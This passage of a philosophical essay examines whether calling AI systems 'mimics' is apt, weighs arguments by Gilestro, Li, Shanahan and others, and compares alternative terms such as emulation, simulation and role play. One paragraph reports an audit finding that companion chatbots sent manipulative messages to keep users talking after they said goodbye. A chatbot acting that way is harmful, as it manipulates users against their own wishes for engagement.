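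Gilestro also claims that calling something mimicry implies that it lacks a property the real thing has. If nobody can say what that property is, then "mimics intelligence" just means "does the same thing as an intelligent being". The phrase "mere mimicry" does imply that something is missing, but mimicry as Schwitzgebel and Pober define it does not, since a viceroy butterfly can be a mimic even if it is toxic.

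Gilestro's formal argument uses the same rule of probability as the shop assistant example. If a critic says that real intelligence requires an essence, E, and every possible observation is equally likely with or without E, then the fraction is always 1 and nobody can ever learn whether E is present. He concludes that E only protects the critic's verdict. The Mimicry Argument requires the fraction to be close to 1 only for the behaviour that a system copied, so other evidence can still count.

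The two sides also agree that a system's history is evidence. Gilestro imagines that explorers recover one of today's language models from an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal representations but no record of how it was made. He expects many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the model we have. He doesn't call this irrational, but he asks how much history can still count as evidence once researchers have examined the system itself.

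### Can one doubt a perfect mimic?

Shurui Li (2025), in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, argues that such doubts eventually spread to other people. Li imagines an artificial system that no observation or interaction could distinguish from a human being. It converses, learns, shows apparent joy and remains consistent over the years. Anyone who denies that it is conscious while crediting other people with consciousness faces a dilemma:

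- The denier can say that the system lacks something hidden, such as inner experience, the right biology or the right origin. But we don't check for these things in other people either, so the denier loses the grounds for believing that other people are conscious.
- The denier can accept that behaviour never justifies belief in another mind. The result is a form of solipsism, in which each of us can know only that we ourselves are conscious.

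Li argues that suspending judgement doesn't help, because someone who is agnostic about the mimic should be agnostic about people too. Looking inside the system for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness doesn't help either, since nobody requires a brain scan before believing that a friend is in pain. Li's conclusion is only about what we are justified in believing, not about whether a perfect mimic would be conscious.

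The argument works against a critic who simply asserts that the machine has no inner experience, but less well against one who appeals to its origins, because origins are often a matter of record. A woman who answers the telephone doesn't usually check whether the voice is a recording. If she learns that it is, she stops assuming that the caller can hear her, but she has no reason to doubt everyone else who has phoned. We can rely on a background assumption without checking it and still give it up in a particular case when we learn that it is false there. Schwitzgebel and Pober reason this way when they reject the principle that aliens and robots should face the same tests.

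Brain scans and their equivalents may help us judge whether a system is conscious when its ordinary behaviour is no longer good evidence, though we don't need them to judge our friends. Li allows that researchers might one day develop reliable markers of consciousness beyond ordinary behaviour, and says they would then have to apply them to everyone.

The Mimicry Argument would also be hard to apply to a perfect mimic. To stay indistinguishable from a person through years of varied interaction, a system would probably need a lasting memory and some representation of itself and others. Having these would strengthen the case that it had at least some of the capacities it displayed, though not necessarily experience.

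### Four conclusions people draw from the word

None of the definitions of mimicry or copying implies that a mimic can't exceed human ability, though people who call a system a mimic often conclude this. Some chess networks outplayed the people they had copied, and Schwitzgebel and Pober consider it an advantage of their argument that it allows AI to surpass people. People may make this mistake partly because they picture the system copying one person. Shanahan pointed out in 2022 that a language model captures text that an enormous population produced collectively. It can therefore draw on expertise in many fields, and its answers need not be those of an average person.

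A more modest worry about reliability has better support. Shanahan thought that when the models of that time reasoned correctly, they were mimicking well-formed arguments in their training text or the user's request. He wrote that one could fully trust such a model only after finding a mechanism inside it that follows logic, and he suggested embedding models in procedures that follow logic. Having the proof assistant Lean check a model's proofs serves a similar purpose.

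Comparative psychologists include a lack of understanding in their definition of mimicry, so a mimic in their sense understands nothing. But a researcher has to establish that a system lacks understanding before calling it a mimic, so the label can't serve as evidence of that lack. By Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, mimicry only makes a system's output weaker evidence of understanding.

Even "stochastic parrot" implies less than people often suppose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the metaphor concerns models' relation to meaning and doesn't deny that they have capacities or learned internal structure. It relies on a theory that ties meaning to speakers' intentions and to things in the world. According to a rival theory, distributional semantics, a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, which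 a model could learn from text. Freire and colleagues think neither this theory nor the discovery of internal representations settles whether models understand as people do.

Calling a model insincere is a stronger claim than calling its words unreliable. An insincere person says one thing while believing or feeling another, as Austin's pretenders did. A card printed with "With deepest sympathy" is neither sincere nor insincere, although the person who sends it may be either. If a chatbot's "I'm glad" is no evidence of its internal state, it doesn't follow that the chatbot feels something else. Evidence that its internal state contradicts its words could justify calling it insincere, but labeling it a "mimic" doesn't provide that evidence.

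Sometimes the company deserves the accusation of insincerity. Freire and colleagues describe De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps, which found manipulative messages intended to keep users talking after they had said goodbye. One app, Flourish, showed no such pattern, so the messages were a design choice rather than unavoidable. A company that has a chatbot express sadness to hold a customer's attention may be insincere even if the chatbot is incapable of insincerity.

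People also draw the opposite kind of conclusion, that a system which imitates us so well must work as we do inside. Imitation, in the strict sense of copying a method, would support this for the imitated skill, but researchers would first have to show that the method is the same. Emulation would instead suggest that the system works differently from us.

### Other words

Each of the usual substitutes avoids some of these conclusions and encourages others.

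| Term | What it describes well | What it can wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Human examples caused the resemblance | The output repeats particular passages |
| Emulation | The system reaches a human result by its own method | The system has the result as its aim, or never uses human methods |
| Prediction | The task in pretraining | The system can do nothing except guess at text, even after training with rewards |
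| Simulation | One network can produce many different characters | The output is never the real thing |
| Role play | A character's words need not be taken at face value | Somebody with beliefs of their own is playing the part |

Calling a system's thinking a "simulation" is especially likely to prejudge whether it really thinks. The philosopher John Searle, whom Schwitzgebel and Pober quote, remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to "leave us all wet". But a computer that simulates a person adding 36 and 59 produces the real sum. Thinking might be more like the storm or more like the sum, and we can't tell which from the word "simulation".

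"Copying" implies the least about what happens inside the system, so it is the safest of these words when we know only the cause of a resemblance. "Prediction" is more exact for pretraining, but it is misleading as a description of everything an assistant does. "Role play" describes a chatbot's claim to have enjoyed its breakfast better than it describes an email the chatbot has actually sent.

Describing AI systems in human terms also carries risks. Shanahan thought it harmless to say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because everyone knows this is shorthand. Such shorthand is easier to take literally when it describes a language model. He accepted saying that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but advised against saying that it "knows" something unless we keep in mind how it works. His reasons applied most clearly to simple question-answering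 systems. He thought talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that could check its statements against the world and correct them, and many current agents do some of this.

Freire and colleagues also accept mental terms as shorthand if speakers make clear what they are claiming. They report proposals to replace "reasoning traces" with "intermediate computations", and "hallucination" with "confabulation", "mirage" or "bullshit". These alternatives are metaphors too. "Mimic" has a related problem, since it is an active verb that can suggest someone is trying to resemble someone else, even when the speaker wants to deny that the system is someone.

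There is less evidence that particular words do harm than this advice might suggest. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, described by Freire and colleagues, people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, but people who credited it with consciousness were not. The study did not show that these beliefs caused anyone to take the advice. In experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, faulty advice from an AI assistant made people's answers less accurate than if they had worked without help, but the experiments didn't test whether humanlike wording was responsible. If the main danger is misplaced trust in a system's competence, "knows" and "understands" may need more care than "feels".

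Very cautious wording can also hide useful information. Freire and colleagues suggest replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that its output contains the answer. The replacement would be true of both a model that guessed correctly once and one that can explain the answer, apply it to a new case and correct someone who gets it wrong. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know which of these things it can do, and how often it fails.
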